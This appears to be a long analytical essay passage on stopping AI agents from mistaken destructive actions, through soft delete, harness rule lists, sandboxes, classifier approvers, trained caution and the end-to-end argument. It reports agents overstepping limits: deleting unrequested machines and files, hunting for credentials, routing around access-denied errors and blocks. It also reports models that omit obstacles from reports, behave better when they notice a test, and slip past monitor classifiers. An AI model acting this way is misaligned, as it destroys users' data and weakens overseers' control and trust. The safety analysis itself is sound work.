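But the objection doesn't apply to safeguards that work without a confirmation. With soft delete, a script sends the same request and gets the same reply at the same speed, and most scripts don't need to know that the data still exists for two days. Some do need immediate erasure, for example to remove personal data or free up space. The provider can offer that as a separate operation with its own permission, which the customer grants once when setting up the script, while a person is still present to decide. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule of this kind a *prescript*. People must follow it before they get access, which leaves room for human judgement about whether access is needed.

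A provider can also split deletion into two requests. The first returns a list of what would be deleted and a single-use code, and the second uses the code to carry out the deletion. This can help a mistaken agent, which isn't trying to get past the check. The first reply might show, for example, that the volume belongs to production and that an application wrote to it four seconds ago, which the model didn't know when it chose the volume. Critics regard the second request as a mere delay because a script or an agent can make both calls, and they are right about hostile clients. Yao and colleagues suggest returning a preview without acting, but they didn't test how often it makes a model stop. Until somebody does, a provider shouldn't rely on a preview to protect data it can't restore.

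For those cases, the provider can send the confirmation request outside the agent's channel, for instance to the account owner's phone. This interrupts unattended scripts, so it suits only a few operations on resources the owner has marked as important. Providers can also limit the disruption by applying new rules only to new tokens. A provider can't require human confirmation for every deletion without breaking old scripts, but that doesn't justify giving every token the power to erase data immediately and permanently.

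### Permitted, and still wrong

Surapani and colleagues hold that an agent may act only if the right person has authorised this particular action, within the scope they intended and in the current context. A service can check the person and the action, but not what the person intended.

Oracle built a prototype, the Intent Authorization Engine, to supply this missing information. In Oracle's example, a user who has permission to read and delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The engine records the request in a form the agent can't change. If the agent then tries to delete the report, the engine blocks the call, although the storage service would have accepted it based on the user's permissions. The engine, an intermediary in front of the storage service, can do this only because it receives the user's request.

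Showing a report and deleting it are easy to tell apart. A request like "Clear out the storage left over from last month's test" is harder to check, because it calls for a deletion but leaves open which volume the employee meant. An engine that compared only the type of action with the request would approve deleting either volume.

An email service has even less information to work with. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a price proposal to Anna, and the address book contains two Annas at competing firms. The mail server receives one message from a valid user to a known contact, well below any bulk limit. The user's token permits sending, and both addresses exist. The server could hold the message for a minute in case the employee notices a mistake, but it has no basis for choosing between the two Annas.

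## Enforcement in the agent's harness

The agent's harness might be able to detect that a price proposal is addressed to the wrong one of two Annas, which a mail server can't do. If the employee named the client earlier in the conversation, the harness can compare that name with the address the model chose and stop a message to the wrong firm before it reaches the mail server.

The harness also handles every tool the agent uses, whereas each service receives only the requests meant for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The site would have received an ordinary upload from a valid user. The harness had the user's request and the earlier call to the internal drive, and its check refused the upload. *SAFEHARNESS*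 (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about attacks, noting that a filter outside the harness receives the tool call but not the poisoned web page that led to it.

What the harness lacks is the service's records, such as whether a live application is using a volume.

### From proposal to execution

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a simple version of the process. The harness first classifies the proposed action, for example as reading a file, running a command or deleting something. It then compares the action with a list of rules, which may apply to a tool, a folder, a web address or a pattern in the command's text. Depending on the rule, it allows the action, refuses it or asks the user. If the action goes ahead, the harness can run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the action can reach.

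Claude Code can also have a second model approve actions in place of the user, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. File reads and searches run unchecked because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder do too because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the second model, a *classifier* that decides whether to allow them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

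| Method | Basis for the decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A person's reading of the displayed action | The person approves without reading |
| Rule list | The tool, path, address or command text | A different command has the same effect |
| Sandbox | Limits set before the task | The wrong action is possible within the limits |
| Classifier | The conversation and the proposed action | The model misjudges what the user agreed to |

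### Rules, tool lists and sandboxes

Rules are fast and predictable. In Aravind's 14 test calls, AgentWall took about 0.2 milliseconds on average and made the expected decision 13 times. In the other call, it refused a command to delete the temporary folder /tmp/test when it should have asked the user, because a rule against deleting "/", the root of the disk, matched any path that began with that character. Text matching can also make the more dangerous mistake of letting a forbidden command through. A rule against a particular database command won't match if the agent runs a script containing that command.

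A stricter approach is to remove forbidden tools from the list the model receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with written instructions, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 200 tasks gave the model a reason to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue an urgent refund. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and banned all others, the rate was 4 percent for Llama, 11.5 percent for Haiku and 37 percent for Qwen. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was zero for all three models.

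The fair comparison is between 4 to 37 percent and zero. Lee and Lee cite 48.5 to 68.5 percent as the result of prompt-only control, and Uppala's abstract gives the same impression, but the models in that condition had no instructions about which tools they could use. The 4 to 37 percent range probably still overstates the everyday risk, because every task was adversarial and the models had to call some tool. The zero follows from the design and would hold for any model.

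Filtering had mixed effects on legitimate work. In a second test, with 140 permitted requests and models free to call no tool, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9 percent with instructions alone to 82.1 percent, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 percent. It also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted tool, such as a terminal, which can do almost anything. Lee and Lee found a similar limit when they tried to keep protected data from a model. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases under written instructions and in none under an enforced rule. But the rule covered only named fields, and sensitive values elsewhere got through in all seven tests.

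A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, however the agent words it, but can't determine whether the command suits the task. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious because somebody has to configure each new capability. It adds that any task that needs network access weakens the isolation.

Running a command in a sandbox can also show its effects before anyone approves it, as in the system that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes. In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the requested command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's classifier allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. After the trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, the approver blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. But a local trial can't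 show what a delete request would do at a cloud host, or what would happen after somebody reads an email.

### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt leaves the decision with the person who knows the purpose of the task. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic post. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands and users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them.

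Other evidence suggests that many people stop reading approval prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do.

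Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. The change over time is more informative. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

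People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that those who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had reason to stay alert. A developer may answer dozens of harmless prompts before a dangerous one appears. Those prompts are also often less helpful than the ones in Yan's study. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show a raw command on a single line.

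Participants in Yan's study who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue and found that showing fewer prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. This favours reserving prompts for irreversible actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can limit the damage from a long series of edits, but a single delete request finishes before anyone can react.

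### A second model as the approver

Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name found by a real search from one the model invented.

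Several of its rules address mistakes like the one at PocketOS. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should refuse because the agent is guessing which job the user meant. It should also refuse when an agent gets a login error and starts searching for other access tokens. The PocketOS agent did nearly the same thing, but it was running in Cursor, whose guardrails didn't stop it.

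The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the two checks together blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless calls. They also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

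Anthropic's later tests show lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study of testers and 7 percent of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12 percent before Anthropic improved the classifier. But in both tests, people had planted the danger. The earlier 17 percent miss rate remains Anthropic's best published estimate for an agent that oversteps on its own initiative, which is the more relevant case for accidental deletions.

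Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, so the classifier may not have caused the difference. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

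### Whether blocked agents finish the job

Refusing a bad action doesn't complete the user's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where they had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity first. The agent's own model, under a separate prompt, reviewed each tool call before it ran, and the agent could revise a rejected call. In the best case, this verifier stopped 94 percent of the proposed calls that broke a rule. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation.

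The results don't show that the blocking made the agents useless, because the share of safe successes was already between 0 and 2.6 percent without the verifier. Overall success barely changed with the verifier, rising from 22.7 to 23.3 percent for the larger model on airline tasks. The main measured drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

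The 94 percent figure, which comes from the larger model's shop tasks, is puzzling because an automated audit found invented customer or order identifiers in 93.7 percent of those conversations. The verifier and the audit may have applied different standards. Both models were also fairly small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication.

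*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result on the same benchmark, with stronger models and exact rules. One rule requires the agent to look up the customer and confirm that an order is theirs before opening it. A program checks each proposed call against the rules, and if a call breaks one, the model has to generate another. Compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

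*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a check can help an agent succeed by stopping a bad change to the records that would have made the task impossible to finish. But somebody has to write the rules, and the harness needs the facts to apply them. For example, Kamath and colleagues' refund rule compares the requested payment method with the one on the original order. A harness can enforce this rule only if the shop gives it access to the order.

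### What a check can guarantee before a final action

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves limits on any check that must decide before an action takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. A check that has every fact it needs can enforce a rule without blocking permitted behaviour only if every violation happens at a definite step, which the check can recognise and refuse. "Never send one recipient more than 1,000 dollars a day" meets this condition because the check can keep a daily total for each recipient and refuse any payment that would take it over the limit.

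The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet the condition, because the confirmation is still in the future when the agent proposes the payment. The check could allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that the agent would have confirmed.

A system can enforce this rule if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A payment service can do this by accepting the payment and delaying the transfer, much as Railway now accepts a deletion but keeps the data for 48 hours. The delay lets the service enforce rules that it could not enforce by approving or rejecting each request immediately.

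*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about an agent that releases software. If a release can't be stopped once it starts, it may go live after the company has frozen all releases because of an incident. Splitting the release into two phases gives the harness a later step it can still block.

Many useful rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains private data, and a classifier will sometimes get this wrong. Making the classifier stricter reduces misses but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that the available information determines the best possible trade-off, and that no combination of models can beat it without more information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment.

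A small miss rate also becomes a larger risk over many actions. If a fraction *q* of actions is dangerous and the check independently misses a fraction *β* of those, the chance that at least one gets through in *H* actions is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*. For example, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17 percent of these, the chance of at least one miss over 1,000 actions is about 16 percent.

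Tests on recorded actions can't fully predict how a check will perform, because agents react to refusals. Two agents may behave identically without a check, but after a refusal one may stop while the other tries something else harmful. Ray ran a small agent through 949 simulated tasks with and without a strict model-based check. With the check, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18 percent. In a smaller paired comparison, five attacks succeeded only when the check was on. Kamath and colleagues achieved a better trade-off between stopping attacks and completing tasks, probably because they used exact rules and stronger models.

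### Actions that take another route

A harness can block only the actions that pass through it. Gu and Zhu's proof of safety assumes that the model can act only through the harness, which is false for an agent with an unchecked terminal. The harness also governs only its own agents. A firm might use one agent in a code editor, another in a browser and a third in a cloud host's dashboard, all with access to the same account. Strict rules for the first have no effect on the other two.

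The agent builder can narrow these routes. A sandbox can block every network address that the task doesn't need, so a request to a blocked cloud host never leaves the machine. A company can do something similar for all its agents with a network gateway. The harness can also keep credentials where the model can't reach them and attach them only to calls it has approved, so an agent that searches the disk for a token finds nothing. Lin and colleagues go further and issue permissions that expire after a set time or number of calls. In Gu and Zhu's design, each approval covers one deployment, so an agent can't use it twice.

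A sandbox that blocked Railway's address would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and the agent didn't need access to Railway for its task. But customers can turn such protections off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The protections also help less when the agent's job is to manage the cloud host. The sandbox must then allow the host's address, and the harness must attach the credential to some delete requests. If the model picks the wrong volume in one of these requests, the harness has only an identifier with which to detect the mistake.

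## Caution trained into the model

A model about to delete the wrong volume can first look it up and compare the service's records with the employee's request. Whether it does so depends largely on its training.

### What developers ask for

Before deleting anything, the model has to recognize that the action is destructive, check that the target is the one the user meant, prefer a recoverable method if there is one (such as taking a snapshot first), and ask the user if doubt remains. The first step is harder than it sounds, because a request may not mention deletion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports the model's risks and tests, warns that "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to commands that permanently erase work.

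In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task, as when a user wants a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes the files, from understanding the task but carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". To limit bad execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay.

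These norms call for judgement, and no program could check whether a model had followed them. The words "as appropriate" leave the model to decide whether to ask. Developers also don't want it to ask every time. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault, because a model can use them to avoid work.

### Training against overwritten work

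*The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that models learn in settings where backing out carries no penalty. Developers then give them tools for deleting customers and transferring funds, described in the same neutral way as a tool for checking the weather. The post overstates how uniform training is, but the problem is real. Developers can reset a training environment after every run, so a deletion there has no consequences for the model unless they add a penalty.

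OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave those edits alone, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A simulated user made conflicting edits during training, and OpenAI rewarded the model if it didn't revert them. OpenAI then built a test of the same ability.

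The table gives the published scores. A score of 1 would mean the model always avoided destroying the user's changes. The first five scores come from a copy of OpenAI's results on the website OwnYourAI, and the rest come from the GPT-5.6 card.

| Model | Avoided destroying changes | Also completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
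| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The failure rate fell from 24 percent with GPT-5.2-Codex to 12 percent with GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that the training worked, but it rose again with GPT-5.6. Part of the rise may be because OpenAI gave earlier models extra prompts urging caution but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. These rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because OpenAI planted the conflicting edits to make the test hard.

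The test is also narrow. It measures whether a model preserves someone else's edits in a shared workspace, so a model could score well and still delete the wrong cloud volume. No conflict over edits arose at PocketOS.

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost that mistake inside OpenAI. According to a summary by the company's automated monitor, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find their names, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might have been lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating actions as permitted unless clearly prohibited, and says that system prompts that stress persistence can make the problem worse. Agent builders write many of those prompts, so they can weaken the caution a developer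 has trained into the model.

Customers soon had similar losses. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a July blog post, lists three users who reported deletions by Sol. One, Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Another, the developer Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after Sol ran destructive tests that nobody had requested. OpenAI explained that the model had deleted home folders by mistake after trying to point the HOME variable, which holds the location of a user's files, at a temporary folder. The news summary *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models* lists more safety training among the fixes, along with new instructions and stronger automated checks on deletion commands.

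### Results for newer models

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a wider range of examples, including examples of common sense when acting as an agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, where every task could still be done safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy telling the model when to get the user's approval. The table shows how often three kinds of unintended outcome occurred.

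| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra's results no longer included destructive actions, but they still included unauthorised payments and messages. Soft delete and backups can't reverse those, so other safeguards help least with Astra's remaining failures.

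Results also depend heavily on how hard the test is. In the GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 0.98 for seeking confirmation before financial transactions. On the harder workplace test, it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4 percent of cases, even with the policy in place.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, sampling a new final turn from each model. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. None of the card's four examples from Astra involves a deletion. In one, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service without permission and used it to read Slack messages, which is close to an earlier step in the PocketOS case. Searches for credentials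 were among the few problems the monitor flagged more often for Astra than for Sol.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severity 3 flags, so awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found signs of awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

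Asking for permission is only a safeguard if the model waits for an answer. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra tried to ask the user before certain actions in 81 percent of cases. In 27 percent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and sometimes its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. Clear limits reduced Astra's attacks on outside targets from 60 of 499 runs, when the instructions didn't mention internet access, to 2 of 500, when they ruled it out more explicitly.

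OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, though GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested. The new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent left out a deletion, the customer might not notice until the recovery period had ended.

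The closest comparison for Claude comes from a competitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra next generation work* reports that, in a company test that included deleting data and sharing files too widely, Astra produced 89 percent fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 percent fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Fable's rate was a little under half of Sol's. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also describes Sol as much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models on destructive actions and planted instructions. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that Anthropic considered Mythos both its best-aligned model and its riskiest, because its failures were rare but could be "extremely capable and reckless". An average score can't distinguish such a model from one that makes many small mistakes.

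### Where the model is the best safeguard

Trained caution applies to every service the agent can reach, including old ones with no soft delete, narrow tokens or confirmation step. It also covers files on the user's computer, and it still applies when the customer turns off the harness's checks. *The Agentic Blast Radius* notes that every deletion by Sol it found occurred in full-access mode, without a sandbox. In that mode, the model's judgement was the main safeguard left, and it failed. The reports of these deletions therefore support better training as much as they support sandboxes.

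The model is also well placed to judge purpose. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it has the results of earlier tool calls as well as the conversation, and it can look up missing information. Training the model to look up a volume before deleting it would require no change to the service.

This advantage depends on how well the model understands people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz summarizes early reactions and writes that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's summary, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will automatically make fewer such mistakes.

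Trained caution also affects whether other safeguards work, such as deletion protection that the agent has permission to turn off. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as access-denied errors. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. Even so, a tool provider's refusal will stop some models far more reliably than others, and the provider doesn't choose which model its customers use.

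A developer can also keep a model off every service at once by not releasing it. In September 2026, Kobie reported that OpenAI had held back a new model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks (*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

### Whether safety can rest on judgement

*Parallax* argues that no method that works at the level of language, such as a system prompt, an output filter or training on human feedback, can make an agent safe. It says these methods improve the model's judgements but don't limit its actions, and compares them to asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce.

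This argument is strong when the threat is an attacker. Safety instructions and planted text reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker who persuades the model has also defeated its caution. Mistakes can have a similar effect. If a model wrongly believes that a volume belongs to staging, it will probably also judge that deleting it is harmless. Its caution then fails because of the belief it should have questioned, but a recovery period would still allow the volume to be restored.

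But the claim goes too far if it means that trained judgement contributes nothing. *Parallax* concedes that unenforced policies are "effective against accidental misuse", and most of the losses described so far were accidents. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) treats accidental harm as the most common failure and presents outside checks as a complement that catches mistakes a trained model still makes.

*Parallax* also proposes using a language model to evaluate some actions that fixed rules can't settle. If judgement at the level of language can't support safety, that part of the design can't either. Running the evaluator in a separate process, which the agent can't alter, makes the check harder to bypass but doesn't help the evaluator determine which volume the employee meant.

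The published tests don't resolve the issue. They ran 280 adversarial test cases directly through the validator, without the agent's model, and the validator blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks in its default configuration. This is a sensible way to measure protection against a compromised model, but it can't show how many of those calls a cautious model would have made, or whether the validator would catch an ordinary delete request with the wrong identifier.

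Training can make mistakes rarer but can't rule them out, so it shouldn't be the only protection for data that nobody can restore. OpenAI's practice is consistent with this. The Astra card says there is "no substitute" for the model's underlying alignment, yet OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment with sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The GPT-5.6 card also tells users to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks.

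### Ten deletions a day

The GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, but that "absolute rates remain low". Whether a rate is low enough depends on how often people use the model and who is harmed when it fails.

Suppose a model causes one harmful deletion in every 100,000 sessions, and people run a million sessions a day. That would average ten harmful deletions a day, or about 3,650 a year. These figures are hypothetical because no developer has published a real rate for harmful deletions. Astra's severity 3 rate, about 63 in 100,000 tasks, isn't a substitute because it covers many other kinds of behaviour and comes from OpenAI's own staff. It may also miss honest mistakes like the deleted home folders, because the monitor looks for signs of misalignment in the model's reasoning.

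Rates this low are hard to measure before release. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without a harmful deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A developer would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. If a simulation as large as Astra's had contained no deletions, the true rate could still have been as high as about 5.5 in 100,000, or 55 deletions a day at a million sessions a day.

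The developer sees 99.999 percent of sessions pass without such a loss. If it trained the model to ask one extra question in every hundred sessions, users would face 10,000 more interruptions a day. Even if those questions prevented all ten deletions, there would be 1,000 interruptions for each deletion prevented. Many users would find the product worse, and some would start approving actions without reading the questions. A developer that weighs the total annoyance against the total harm could reasonably decide to leave the model as it is.

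The developer can average its failures over millions of sessions, but a customer has only one production database. A firm that runs 20 sessions on each of 250 working days runs 5,000 a year. If one session in 100,000 causes a harmful deletion, the firm's chance of at least one such deletion in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5000, or about 5 percent. The firm may accept that risk if it would lose only a few hours' work, but the same risk is alarming if it would lose the only copy of its customers' bookings.

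The failures may also come in clusters. Customers using the same model are exposed to the same flaws, so a new version with a harmful new behavior can cause many losses in the same week, as Sol's release in July suggests. A firm can become less safe overnight because the model behind its agent has changed, even if the firm has changed nothing in its own setup.

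## The end-to-end argument and where a safeguard can be complete

A firm whose agent may become less careful overnight can add checks in the harness, in an intermediary or at the service, and then has to decide which it could do without. Network engineers faced a similar choice about how much error checking to build into a network and how much to leave to the attached computers. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) gave an answer in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that became a core design principle of the internet. They argued that some functions can be complete only with the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of the connection. A partial version inside the network may still be worth having, but only to improve performance.

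### Moving a file carefully

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B without damaging it. A's disk may return the wrong data. Software, a processor or memory on either computer may make a copying error. The network may lose, alter or duplicate part of the file, and either computer may crash halfway through.

A network that guarantees perfect delivery prevents only the network's own errors. To catch other errors, the program stores the file with a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, the program tries the transfer again. The program needs this check even if the network is perfect, and because the check also catches network errors, the network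 doesn't have to be perfect.

At M.I.T., programmers relied on the network instead. It had a checksum for each hop between gateways, but nothing protected the data while a gateway held it. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

Checks inside the network can still save time. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives intact on only about 37 percent of attempts, and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Resending each lost message is much quicker than repeating the whole transfer. Designers can therefore decide how much checking to put in the network based on performance, since correctness doesn't depend on it.

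A network can discard a message that it has accidentally delivered twice. But if an application gets no reply and sends its request again, the network receives what look like two different messages. Similarly, if an agent pays an invoice, gets a timeout and pays again, a gateway receives two valid payments. The bank can discard the second if the harness labels both as the same payment. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar scheme in a storage system, where each write named an object and a version so that the server could recognise a repeat. But if the model plans the payment afresh and the harness gives it a new label, the bank can't tell the repeat from a payment for a second invoice.

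The checksum comparison can come after a file transfer because the program can repeat a transfer that went wrong. Retrying cannot undo a deletion with no backup, so the complete check must come before the service makes the change, or the service must keep the change reversible until somebody has checked the result. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of the second approach.

### What counts as an end

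How the end-to-end argument applies depends on what the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live phone call with a recorded voice message. On a call, a delay is worse than a little noise, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing a recording can't ask, so accuracy matters more, and a short delay in storing the message does no harm. An agent that works while its user watches is like the phone call, since it can ask which volume the user meant. An agent that runs overnight is more like the recording, and a service can delay the agent's deletions with little harm.

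Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as an end in a delete request, and the choice affects who should own the safeguard.

### A person's intention and a changed record

The ends may be what the employee wants and the record that changes. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) supports this with the example of a woman in St. Louis who moves a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. The computers are the ends of the transfer, but both act for the woman who wants the file moved. An agent and its harness are intermediaries in the same sense. The function to complete is "delete the volume the employee meant and no other". The harness has the employee's words and the service has the volume's current state, so both need checks.

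An early check in the harness can't replace a later one at the service, because the facts may change in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw had disclosed and fixed. In 12, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. In the other five, the approval still applied after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

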